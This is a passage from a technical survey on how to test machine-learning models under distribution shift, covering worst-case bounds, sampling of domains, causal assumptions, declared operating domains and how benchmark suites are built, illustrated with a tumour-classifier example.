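where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible answers and $d$ the number of input dimensions. For two answers, ten dimensions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 5,500 domains before a constant factor that the formula leaves open. The company with the tumour classifier has three.

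## Ways of bounding the space, and what a finite test then proves

The Gaussian assumption behind that figure is one way to connect tested domains to untested ones. Arjovsky argues that if such an assumption is too strong, real problems won't satisfy it even approximately, and if it is too weak, it has no practical use. Four other kinds of assumption are common. Developers can limit how far the new distribution may lie from the old one, treat domains as random draws from a population, assume that some causal mechanism stays fixed, or specify the conditions in which the system may operate.

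Any of these lets a finite test give evidence about infinitely many shifts, but they differ in how they handle a factor that nobody listed. Suppose that for the tumour classifier this factor is ink. Pathologists at some hospitals circle suspicious areas on the slide in pen, and the classifier has learned to treat the circle as a sign of tumour.

### The worst case within a stated distance

Let $D$ measure the distance between two distributions, and let $\rho$ be the largest distance the developer wants to allow for. The worst-case error is

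$$\sup_{Q:\;D(Q,P)\le\rho}R_Q(f),$$

the highest error that $f$ has under any distribution within that distance of $P$ (strictly, the least upper bound). Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to make this quantity small. Distributionally robust evaluation leaves the model as it is and only estimates the quantity, often from the ordinary test set.

The easiest version lets the new distribution be any subgroup of the old one above a given size. Suppose the classifier gets 5 per cent of cases wrong overall, and the subgroup makes up 10 per cent of cases. Among 1,000 slides there are 50 errors, and a subgroup of 100 slides could contain all of them, so its error could be as high as 50 per cent but no higher. In general, a model with overall error $e$ has an error of at most $\min(1,e/\alpha)$ on any subgroup with share $\alpha$.

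This holds for every subgroup of that size, whether or not anyone has identified it. If a tenth of the slides at the training hospitals carry ink, the error on those slides is at most 50 per cent. The bound does not apply to ink if none of the training slides carry it.

The same arithmetic can start from the error the company can tolerate. If that is 20 per cent, every subgroup that makes up at least a quarter of cases is safe. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) gives an estimator for this smallest safe share. Small subgroups are hard to certify because only a fraction $\alpha$ of the test data comes from the worst subgroup of share $\alpha$, and the allowance for sampling error grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$.

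However, the only information the bound $e/\alpha$ uses about a classifier is its overall error, so it adds nothing to an ordinary test score. Two classifiers with 5 per cent error get the same bound, even if one makes errors across all groups and the other makes nearly all of them on younger patients. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to restrict the subgroups. In the method of *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020), users specify which variables' distributions may change, which must stay fixed, and a population share. The method then finds the worst-performing subgroup of that size, which the developer can print as a "warning label".

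The classifier in the earlier example mislabels 4 per cent of slides from older patients and 20 per cent from younger ones, so a change in the age mix alone cannot push its error above 20 per cent. This limit is far tighter than the unrestricted one, but it does not cover ink unless somebody adds ink to the list.

### Finding the smallest damaging shift

Few developers know what value of $\rho$ to choose. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, turn the problem round. The developer names an intolerable loss $y$, and the method computes how small a shift could cause it:

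$$I_y(P)=\inf_Q\big\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P):\ \mathbb{E}_Q[R]\ge y\big\}.$$

Here $R$ is the loss, or the expected loss given the variables that may shift. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)$ is the average, over cases drawn from $Q$, of the logarithm of the ratio of each case's probability under $Q$ to its probability under $P$. The most damaging $Q$ multiplies each case's probability under $P$ by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda R}$, so high-loss cases become more common.

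Suppose the company cannot tolerate an error of 10 per cent. Its classifier has an error of 4.8 per cent on a test set in which 5 per cent of slides come from younger patients. If only the age mix may change, the error reaches 10 per cent when the share of younger patients rises to 37.5 per cent, a divergence of about 0.49. If $Q$ may re-weight individual slides freely, making the misclassified slides about twice as common produces the same error at a divergence of 0.023. The same classifier on the same data therefore looks robust or fragile depending on which shifts the evaluator allows.

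*The s-value* (2021) reports the result on a scale from 0 to 1, as $e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ for the smallest shift that changes the sign of a statistical estimate. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough to change the sign. If the estimate is 10 per cent minus the error rate, the classifier scores 0.98 when any re-weighting is allowed and 0.61 when only the age mix can change. To help judge whether 0.61 is good, Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, suggest measuring the divergence between real datasets, such as surveys from different countries. The company could do this with the age records of several hospitals.

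There is some evidence that the measure detects differences that don't show up in an average. Namkoong and colleagues trained two models on 2015 data to predict people's use of healthcare. The models did almost equally well on held-out data from that year, but their performance diverged sharply in later years. In their experiments, the designs that scored as most stable performed well across a range of real and simulated shifts.

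More test data does not remove the allowance for shift. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann work out a confidence interval for the mean of a bell-shaped quantity with standard deviation 1, when the new distribution may differ from the old by a KL divergence of up to $\delta$. Its half-width is

$$\frac{z}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{2\delta},$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence. The first term shrinks as the sample grows. The second stays where it is, at 0.2 standard deviations for $\delta=0.02$.

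KL divergence is infinite whenever $Q$ contains something that $P$ never produces, so ink that is absent from the company's data lies outside every KL-based set. Distances built on moving cases, such as the Wasserstein distance, can include altered inputs. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, combine both kinds of change. They turn a case $\hat z$ with weight $\hat w$ into a case $z$ with weight $w$, at a cost of

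$$\theta_1\,w\,d(z,\hat z)+\theta_2\big(\phi(w)-\phi(\hat w)\big)_+ ,$$

and look for the cheapest set of changes that raises the loss to a chosen level. The function $\phi$ prices changes of weight. An infinite $\theta_1$ permits only re-weighting, and an infinite $\theta_2$ permits only altered inputs. They also make it infinitely costly to change a label, so a hospital that gives the same slide a different diagnosis is out of reach.

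A slide with a pen circle now has a finite distance from the same slide without one. But that distance is large, because $d$ is the squared difference between inputs and a pen circle changes thousands of pixels by a lot. An attacker's alterations change pixels by very little, so a set large enough to include ink would also include a great many attacks, and any classifier would probably perform very badly on the worst case in that set.

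*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) analyses robust satisficing, a method that needs no radius. It requires that the loss exceed a baseline by at most a constant, the fragility measure, times the distance from the training data. The same constant applies at every distance, but the guarantee weakens as the distance grows.

### Searching among plausible shifts

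The worst-case shift within a given distance of the original distribution is often unrealistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. In the paper's simulation, doctors order the test for 73 per cent of sick patients and 27 per cent of healthy ones. If an evaluator selects the 20 per cent of sick patients and the 20 per cent of healthy patients on whom the model performs worst, the result is a population in which doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones.

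Their alternative is to describe the shift by a few numbers, $\delta$, that have a causal meaning, and to bound those. For instance, $\delta$ might be an amount added to the log-odds that a doctor orders the test. A value of 1 raises the testing rate from 27 to 50 per cent for healthy patients and from 73 to 88 per cent for sick ones. Their method uses the training data to estimate the slope and curvature of the loss at $\delta=0$, then finds the shift within the bound that gives the highest loss under the resulting quadratic approximation. The approximation is accurate only for small shifts.

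They tried it on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces, with 31 numbers governing how common traits such as baldness and lipstick are in each group. The search found shifts that lowered accuracy from 91.2 to 87.4 per cent on average. One of them raised the share of older women who are bald from 4.7 to 10.9 per cent, among other changes. They also drew 400 random shifts of the same size, and none lowered accuracy as much. A test suite of 400 randomly chosen shifts would therefore have underestimated the worst-case drop in accuracy.

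Thams and colleagues warn that the worst case will be too optimistic if the specified shifts leave out important real changes. For example, their search over 31 numbers cannot find a problem with ink, because none of those numbers represents ink. Their method varies how often traits occur but not how images with the same traits look, which a new scanner would change.

Simulated images can fill that gap if they resemble real ones. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compared simulated changes of scanner and of patients' recorded sex with real changes. For classifiers trained on a collection of chest X-rays, the simulated and real changes moved the score in the same direction for every combination of model and shift. In another set of comparisons, the directions agreed in 83 per cent of cases. Across pooled runs, the simulated and real changes in score had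 a correlation of 0.95, which is encouraging for shifts we already know how to simulate.

### Domains as random draws

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that worst cases are mostly too unlikely to plan for and that averages hide failures. They suppose that nature draws each domain at random from some population of domains, which nobody needs to be able to describe. The model's error in a domain, $R_e(f)$, is then a random quantity too, and they look at its quantiles:

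$$F^{-1}(\alpha)=\inf\big\{t:\ \Pr_e\big(R_e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha\big\}.$$

With $\alpha=0.9$ and hospitals as domains, the classifier's error is at or below this value at 90 per cent of hospitals. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the worst-case error.

A developer can also fix the tolerable error and bound the share of domains that exceed it. Suppose the classifier fails at a hospital if its error there is above 10 per cent, and let $p$ be the share of hospitals where it fails. The chance that it fails at none of $n$ randomly drawn hospitals is $(1-p)^n$. If the classifier fails at none of ten such hospitals, any $p$ above 0.26 would have made that result less than 5 per cent likely, so 26 per cent is a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure share.

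| Hospitals tested, with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure share |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one hospital in the sample fails, the company needs 93 hospitals instead of 59 for the 5 per cent bound. The sample must exclude hospitals that supplied training data.

The calculation does not depend on the number of hospitals in the country or the kind of shift, so ink needs no special treatment. If a fifth of hospitals use it and the classifier fails at all of them, the chance that 59 random hospitals include none is about two in a million. If only one hospital in a hundred uses it, the sample will miss it more often than not, though the 5 per cent bound still holds. But the bound applies only to the population as it was when the company drew the sample, so it does not cover a pen habit that spreads next year.

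Having very many slides from each hospital does not make up for having few hospitals. Eastwood and colleagues prove that their estimate of the quantile has two sources of error, one that vanishes as the number of examples per domain grows and another that vanishes only as the number of domains grows. Several of the standard benchmarks they used have just four or six domains, too few to compare meaningfully how models perform on the worst domains. A wildlife dataset with 48 test cameras allowed a better comparison. A model with standard training had a median loss of 0.76 across the cameras and 5.25 at the worst one, while a model trained for the 99 per cent quantile had 0.64 and 3.55.

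Even 48 test cameras justify a failure bound only if someone drew them at random, and real test suites are rarely built that way. Researchers use domains whose owners agreed to share data, and those owners tend to have better equipment and tidier records. Researchers may also choose domains because they are difficult, and Eastwood and colleagues note that the test domains in WILDS tend to be more challenging. The domains may also depend on one another. Hospitals, for example, share funders and service providers. If ten hospitals belong to two chains, each with a single laboratory and one type of scanner, the test may provide little more information than two independent draws, for which the bound is 78 per cent.

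Eastwood and colleagues suggest collecting data differently, for example by picking 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data and then deploying to all US hospitals. They admit that this is expensive and that new hospitals could still make the approach fail. It seems feasible for hospitals, which can be sampled from a list, but many products are used in settings that nobody has listed.

With a single dataset, one can still treat the shift as random. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann assume that the data come from a distribution in which every event's probability differs slightly and randomly from its probability in the target population. Such a shift multiplies the usual standard error by a factor $\delta$ (unrelated to the $\delta$ above). They estimate $\delta$ from how much the results vary across several reasonable methods of answering the same question. For a 5 per cent error rate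 measured on 2,000 slides, the usual margin is about one percentage point either way, and $\delta=2$ makes it two. The company's own hospitals probably differ systematically from the rest of the country, so even the wider margin could be too narrow.

### A mechanism that stays fixed

Causal approaches start from a theory of why domains differ, which the sampling approach does not need. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the distribution of the answer given the stable inputs, $P_e(Y\mid X_{inv})$, is the same in every environment $e$, while the relation between the spurious inputs $X_{sp}$ and the stable ones varies.

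A simulation by Eastwood and colleagues shows what this assumption can achieve. It resembles the toy problem from the first section, with a cause $X_1$ of variance 1, an answer $Y=X_1+N_Y$ and a consequence $X_2=Y+N_2$, but here $N_Y$ always has variance 2 and only the variance $v$ of $N_2$ changes between domains. A predictor that uses $X_1$ alone therefore has a mean squared error of 2 everywhere. If the training domain has $v=1$, the best predictor there is $\tfrac13X_1+\tfrac23X_2$, and its error in a domain with variance $v$ is

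$$\frac{2+4v}{9}.$$

This is 0.67 in training, 2 when $v=4$, and about 11 when $v=25$.

If $v$ has no upper limit, the predictor that uses only the cause has the better worst case. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, state more generally that the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case error for particular classes of distributions. If $v$ never exceeds 4, though, the mixed predictor is at least as good in every domain. Thams and colleagues therefore call causal predictors overly conservative when shifts are limited in strength.

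To learn which inputs are stable, a method has to compare environments. Zhou and colleagues study a linear model in which the averages of the spurious features shift between environments. Comparing $m$ environments gives at most $m-1$ independent differences in these averages, so exposing $q$ spurious directions takes at least $q+1$ environments. The company's three hospitals can therefore expose at most two, perhaps the scanner and the stain.

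The number of environments matters less than how much they differ. When the directions are rich enough, the number of examples needed in each environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{m\,\gamma^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $k$ the number of stable ones, and $\gamma$ the size of the differences between environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, but doubling the differences cuts it to a quarter. When $\gamma=0$, even unlimited data may not reveal the stable part. If all three training hospitals use ink in the same way, a circle predicts tumour equally well in each, and no comparison between them can show that the link is spurious.

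Computation can also be an obstacle. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which exhaustive search can find the stable direction from a modest amount of data, but no fast algorithm can if a related problem of finding sparse patterns is as hard as they assume. Two environments are enough to construct such a problem.

The approach works fairly well on ColoredMNIST, an easy benchmark in which a model must tell whether a handwritten digit is below five. Colour indicates the right answer 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent at test time. The digit's shape indicates the right answer 75 per cent of the time throughout. Eastwood and colleagues report 27.9 per cent test accuracy for standard training and 71.4 per cent for their quantile method, close to the 72.1 per cent of a model trained on grey digits. Without a warm-up period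 of standard training, their method reached only 53.4 per cent.

If a model uses only stable inputs, and the distribution of those inputs is also the same everywhere, an ordinary held-out test in one environment measures its error in all of them. The test then also covers any unlisted factor that affects only the spurious inputs. It does not cover a new diagnostic guideline, which changes how the label depends on the stable inputs. A bad result in a new environment can refute an assumption about the type of shift, so Eastwood and colleagues go slightly too far in calling such assumptions "difficult to justify and impossible to test". But good results in every environment tested so far can't confirm the assumption, because the model might rely on something that has not yet varied.

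### A declared operating domain

Developers of automated driving systems write down the conditions in which a system may drive, called its operational design domain. It might consist of mapped roads in one city, in daylight, without snow, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The system has to notice when it is about to leave these conditions and then hand over to a person or stop safely. Developers therefore need to show that it recognises snow, rather than that it drives well in it.

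The tumour classifier could have a similar declaration, covering lymph-node tissue from adults, one stain and two models of scanner. The software can read the scanner model from the image file and reject images from other models. It can't determine from a slide which diagnostic guideline the hospital uses, so the company would have to specify the guideline in the contract.

The declared conditions still include infinitely many situations, and declaring them provides no evidence of how the system performs in those situations. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns systems that learn by acting, recommends testing the relevant combinations of changed conditions. Developers who test only some combinations should limit their claims to those, as in Farquhar and Gal's template.

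Developers have to return to random sampling to put a numerical bound on the failure rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car has fewer than one serious failure per million kilometres, they need to drive about three million kilometres without a serious failure. The test drives also have to resemble how customers will use the car, and a substantial change to the software makes the earlier kilometres weaker evidence.

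ISO 21448, an international road-vehicle standard, covers hazards that arise even though no part is broken, such as when a camera works perfectly but the software misreads the scene. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can test the known hazardous scenarios and redesign the system, but the unknown ones are harder to deal with. For example, a lorry carrying traffic lights could appear while the car is driving in daylight, on a mapped road and below the speed limit, so nothing would trigger a handover to the driver.

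Under the standard, developers are expected to look for such scenarios through analysis, varied testing and monitoring after release, and to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Each discovery moves a scenario from unknown to known, and the developers can then fix the system or narrow its domain. Similarly, a slide with a pen circle would satisfy every condition in the tumour classifier's declaration. The company might discover the ink problem by testing slides from more hospitals, or through a wrong diagnosis. It could then add "no ink on the glass" to the declared conditions.

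## How the shifts in a test suite are chosen

A company that wants to find problems like the ink before release needs a test suite. Unless it draws hospitals at random, somebody has to choose which shifts to include. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, advises developers and subject experts to list the dimensions along which conditions are likely to change, and accepts that the list will be incomplete. One dimension Groh mentions as useful in past work is surgical markings in medical images, which are similar to the pen circles.

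Most published suites come from one of five procedures: applying programmed changes to existing inputs, collecting data from several real sources, splitting an existing dataset unevenly, searching for inputs that models get wrong, or creating new inputs with a simulator or a generative model.

### Programmed corruptions

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made ImageNet-C by applying 15 programmed corruptions to ImageNet photographs. Three add noise, four add blur, four imitate weather or lighting (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four make digital changes such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich picked corruptions they considered frequent in real photographs and named a typical cause for most of them. For example, Gaussian noise appears in low light, and motion blur appears when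 the camera moves.

Publishing a fixed list of corruptions stops researchers from choosing, after the fact, the ones on which their own method does well. Hendrycks and Dietterich, whose benchmark has 15 corruptions, wrote that progress on it "should indicate general robustness gains, as the corruptions are diverse and numerous". They were treating the 15 as a sample from a larger set, although they had not drawn them from one.

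The larger set does appear in their definition of corruption robustness,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\Pr_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big(f(c(X))=Y\big)\Big],$$

where $C$ is a collection of corruptions, each weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the real world. The published score uses other weights. For each corruption $c$, it adds up the model's error rates $E^f_{s,c}$ over the five severities $s$ and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

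$$CE_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

It then averages the 15 corruptions equally, so a view through frosted glass counts as much as JPEG compression. Dividing by AlexNet's error rates also gives more weight to improvements on corruptions where AlexNet made fewer errors. If AlexNet is wrong on 50 per cent of brightened photographs and 90 per cent of noisy ones, a model that is nine points better on both scores 82 per cent for brightness and 90 per cent for noise, so the same gain counts for nearly twice as much on brightness. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, averages 76.7 per cent, with scores ranging from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass. Someone whose photographs vary mainly in brightness would want an average that gives brightness much more weight.

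The procedure favours changes that a short program can make to a finished photograph. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has three noises and four blurs but no rotations, translations or objects that hide part of the scene. Hendrycks and Dietterich did include small rotations and translations in a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, which checks whether a model's answer stays the same from one frame to the next. But none of their programs can show a chair from behind or replace it with a chair from another country.

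An advantage of programmed corruptions is that the evaluator knows exactly what changed and the original labels still apply. They can also approximate real corruptions reasonably well. Researchers have found that training with added Gaussian blur improves performance on naturally blurry photographs.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions, because a network trained on one kind of blur may still fail on another, and its score would overstate its robustness. They supply four extra corruptions, such as speckle noise and lens spatter, for use during development. Developers can follow this advice only if they know what their training images contain, which is one reason the later suite LAION-C uses stranger distortions.

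### Shifts collected from practice

For WILDS, the researchers looked for shifts that arise in applications. As *Wilds* (2020) recounts, they worked with specialists who had already collected data for their own fields, and settled on ten datasets. The shifts include new hospitals, wildlife cameras, countries, years and groups of users. A dataset had to meet three criteria:

- *Performance drop*: standard models do much worse after the shift.
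- *Real-world relevance*: the division into training and test data resembles a situation that users of such a model would face.
- *Potential leverage*: the training data give a method something to learn from, usually several labelled domains.

The relevance criterion rules out, for instance, testing a pedestrian detector at night after training it only on daytime photographs, because any serious training set would include both. It also rules out much of the earlier work on generalising from cartoons to photographs, as in PACS, one of the datasets in the DomainBed collection. The leverage criterion is based on an admission that "models cannot be expected to generalize to arbitrary distribution shifts". The ten datasets therefore represent uses of particular kinds of model in particular fields, and a good average score across them is not an estimate of performance under distribution shifts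 in general.

In one WILDS dataset, models must find heads of wheat in photographs of fields, with training and test images from different countries. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to find even for a model trained there. A raw drop in score would mix this extra difficulty with the effect of the shift, as in the toy problem with the noisier environment. To separate the two, the WILDS developers trained a second model, where they could, on a mixture of old and new domains and tested both models on the same new images. On the wheat images, the ordinary model scored 49.6 per cent and the model trained on the mixture scored 63.3 per cent.

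The datasets they turned down are as informative as the ones they kept:

| Dataset | What changes | What the developers found | In WILDS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour patches (Camelyon17) | Hospital | Accuracy falls from 93.2% to 70.3% | Yes |
| Wheat heads | Country | 63.3% with mixed training, 49.6% without | Yes |
| Objects in driving scenes | Weather, time, place | No substantial drop | No |
| Protein–DNA binding | Type of cell | A drop, but no model fitted all cell types at once | No |
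| Police stops in New York | Race and location | Large disparities that remained after training on the worst-off groups | No |

The driving scenes failed for lack of a drop and the binding data partly for lack of a solution. Requiring both a drop and a solution selects for one kind of shift. If a single model does well on the old and new distributions together, then the quantity $\lambda_H$ from the theorems of Ben-David and colleagues is small, which was their assumption of a shared good classifier. If ordinary training nevertheless produces a drop, then the good classifier exists but training on the old distribution alone does not find it. WILDS contains shifts in this middle region. (The developers ran the mixed-training check on four of the ten datasets. For the others, they relied on having many training domains or on comparisons that are easier to make.)

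Suppose that a hundred shifts occur in some field. Sixty are harmless, 25 lower accuracy by 20 points that a better method could recover, and 15 lower it by 40 points that no available method can recover. The average loss is 11 points. If a suite includes only the 25 recoverable shifts, the measured loss is 20 points, which exaggerates how fragile the model is. A new method that recovers all 20 points would then show no loss on the suite, but its users would still lose six points on average, all from shifts that the suite left out.

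This selection is reasonable for a benchmark meant to help researchers invent better training methods, because they learn little from tests that every method passes or every method fails. It is less suitable for a buyer who wants to know how often a model will fail. The size of the drop also depends on the model, and WILDS measured it with networks that were standard around 2020. A shift that causes a large drop only in newer kinds of model would therefore not have qualified.

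Medical privacy laws also keep many records out of any public suite. Changes in clinical procedure or in the definition of a diagnosis are common in medicine, but the developers left them out because they doubted that a model could learn to handle an abrupt one from past data. They also left out feedback loops like the one involving the clinic's waiting times.

The tumour dataset has further limits that matter to our company. It covers five hospitals, but only one supplies the final test, and the developers warn against tuning a model to that hospital. They also balanced the classes so that half of the test patches contain tumour, which removes the label shift that a real fourth hospital would probably bring. The wildlife dataset has a better split, because its developers divided 323 cameras at random between training, validation and test. This lets us apply the failure bounds from the previous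 section, but only to the pool of cameras the data came from, all from one conservation society.

### Re-splitting an existing dataset

Collecting new data can introduce unintended differences. Critics argued that statistical bias had made the ImageNetV2 test set harder than planned, even though its builders imitated the original ImageNet procedure. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) avoids this problem by taking both its training and test data from ImageNet. It merges ImageNet's narrow classes into broad ones, such as "dog", then puts some of the narrow classes in the training set and the rest in the test set. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise Dalmatians as dogs.

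Santurkar and colleagues first grouped the classes using WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, but it was a poor guide to appearance. WordNet puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", and its branch for dogs is 25 times as large as its branch for cats. The researchers edited the hierarchy by hand until classes at the same level were about equally specific. A computer then divided the narrow classes at random.

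An advantage of dividing the narrow classes at random between training and testing is that a few divisions are enough to estimate the average result over all possible ones. For example, one of the benchmark's four tasks has 17 broad classes with four narrow classes in each. Splitting each four into two and two allows $6^{17}$ different tests, about 17 trillion. ImageNet-C doesn't allow such an estimate, because its corruptions were not sampled at random from a larger set. However, the estimate applies only to other divisions of the same edited hierarchy.

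Santurkar and colleagues also checked that the tasks were solvable, using people instead of a second model. Annotators saw training images in two groups and had to assign test images to one group or the other. The groups were unnamed, so annotators could not simply rely on knowing that a Dalmatian is a dog. Their accuracy fell only slightly on the unseen varieties, while standard models lost more than 30 per cent in most cases. The result shows that the groups look coherent to people, but because people have seen Dalmatians before, it does not show that the training images alone contain enough information to recognise the new varieties.

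*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) generalises re-splitting with two functions, each of which can be replaced. A characterisation function $c$ describes each example along some axis, and a splitting function $f$ (not the trained model here) uses that description to make the example available for training or hold it out. For the tumour classifier, $c$ could be the strength of the stain. If $f$ holds out the palest 15 per cent of slides, the test measures whether the classifier works on stains paler than any it has seen. If $f$ holds out a band in the middle, the classifier only has to handle stains between those it has seen. Replacing $c$ with the patient's age gives another pair of tests from the same slides.

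They applied the recipe to about 45,000 traffic scenes from a dataset recorded for self-driving cars, in which models predict where road users will go next. The percentages show how much the average error of five models changed between familiar and held-out scenes:

| Benchmark | Axis ($c$) | Held-out scenes ($f$) | Error in final position | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | Random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
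| BackgroundAgents | Number of irrelevant road users | Top 15%, with those road users deleted | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | Relevance to the car's safety | Top 15% | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Environments | Shape of the road network | Most clearly separate clusters | +13.0% | −5.4% |

Shifting scenes along a chosen axis also changes anything correlated with that axis. Dangerous scenes, for example, may have more junctions or more pedestrians. Navarro and colleagues say that only the induced shift varies because all scenes come from the same source, but this is true of the recording equipment and not of the scenes themselves. BackgroundAgents deliberately combines two changes, as its test scenes are more crowded than its training scenes and also have road users missing. The models were trained only once on each benchmark, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

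The Environments test is better evidence that unfamiliarity increases the models' errors. Its held-out roads are mostly long, straight corridors, and a simple model given no information about the map or other road users did slightly better on them than on the familiar roads. The held-out scenes were therefore probably no harder in themselves, yet the errors of the four full models rose by 8 to 37 per cent.

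Navarro and colleagues report that any two test sets share between 1 and 9 per cent of their scenes, as evidence that the benchmarks test different things. Two random samples of 15 per cent each would share about 8 per cent by the same measure. The overlap of 9 per cent therefore means that road shape is roughly unrelated to the other two axes, and the overlap of 1 per cent means that scenes with many irrelevant road users rarely have the highest safety scores. They acknowledge that three axes do not cover every possible shift, and suggest adding others, such as location. However, any choice of $c$ and $f$ can only hold out scenes that the cars recorded.

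### Searching for failures

The procedures so far start with a kind of change, but a test suite can also start with a model's mistakes. ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), began as a large pool of photographs of ImageNet objects, downloaded from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. The researchers ran a ResNet-50 on them and deleted every photograph that it classified correctly or for which it gave the correct class more than 15 per cent confidence. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), people then removed images with several objects, leaving 7,500 photographs in 200 categories.

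*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) explains that ImageNet-A was filtered to test models without the easy images, including those that a model can classify using a simple spurious cue. Models that had played no part in the filtering also did poorly on the remaining images. This suggests that different networks share many of their mistakes, and that ImageNet-A's difficulty isn't specific to one network.

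However, a score on such a set is hard to interpret as an error rate. Suppose models A and B each misclassify 20 per cent of the pool, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the researchers keep only the examples A misclassifies, A's accuracy is zero and B's is 80 per cent, although the two models are equally good. Filtering with B would reverse the result. If A and B made the same mistakes, both would score zero. B's score therefore depends on both how good it is and how much its errors resemble A's.

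McCoy and colleagues chose shifts more deliberately for HANS, a language test set published in 2019. Models must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers suspected that models used shortcuts, such as answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, and wrote templates for cases where these shortcuts fail. For example, "The lawyer slept" does not follow from "The judge behind the lawyer slept". Models that did well on ordinary test sets mostly scored far below chance on these cases. HANS shows the cause of a failure far more precisely than ImageNet-A does, but it covers only the shortcuts its builders suspected.

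For ANLI, released later the same year, Nie and colleagues paid writers to compose sentences that would fool a model. The writers could see the model's answers, and other people checked that the intended answers were right. The researchers then trained a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and repeated the process for three rounds. Nobody had to name a shortcut in advance, but the result depended on which models the writers faced and which tricks occurred to them. Groh describes Dynabench, a platform for continuing this kind of collection, as an example of dynamic benchmarking, in which evaluators specify a process for producing test data and keep running it.

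Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, automated much of the search for models that answer questions about images. Their pipeline had five steps:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. The researchers asked GPT-4o which misleading features might explain the errors, and kept 1,717 candidates. Two members of the team reviewed these and accepted 194.
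3. For each accepted case, GPT-4o wrote two short scene descriptions with the same correct answer, only one of which included the misleading feature.
4. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, drew ten pictures of each scene.
5. The researchers kept a case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 cases.

One example shows a person holding an umbrella in sunshine and asks about the weather. The umbrella can lead a model to answer "rainy". If the model changes its answer to "sunny" when the umbrella is removed, the umbrella probably caused the mistake. ImageNet-A doesn't include a test like this for the cause of a mistake.

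With only ten pictures of each kind, though, some cases will pass by luck. A model with an even chance of answering each picture correctly, with or without the feature, would show a gap of at least 30 points in the expected direction about 13 per cent of the time. If three such models made independent errors, at least one would show this gap about a third of the time. The chance is much lower for questions that models answer reliably, and 64 per cent of the accepted cases passed, so most of the 124 are probably genuine. Testing on a second batch of pictures would have removed many of the others.

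All 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored below the guessing rate of 40.7 per cent on the 124 original questions, and the best scored 37.9 per cent. On random questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 64 and 85 per cent. The low scores on the original questions are expected, because those questions were selected for being answered wrongly. They don't measure how often spurious correlations cause errors in ordinary use.

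GPT-4o's own results show how much the selection matters. It scored 15.3 per cent on the original questions, tied for last place. It scored 47.0 per cent and came third on the generated pictures, which test the same misleading features but were not individually selected because GPT-4o had failed on them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GPT-4o may limit the suite to correlations close to that model's training data, and say that the final check with other models is meant to reduce this bias. But that check can only remove questions, so it cannot restore any that were excluded because GPT-4o answered them correctly, even if every other model got them wrong.

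Yang and colleagues also trained models on some of the correlations and tested them on others. Training on generated pictures raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent on original questions with unseen correlations. They interpret this as the model learning a general skill of avoiding shortcuts. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2 to 67.2 per cent, which could also mean it learned something cruder, such as to distrust the most obvious answer. It is hard to tell from this test which explanation is right, because every held-out correlation had passed through the same pipeline.

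### Simulators and generators

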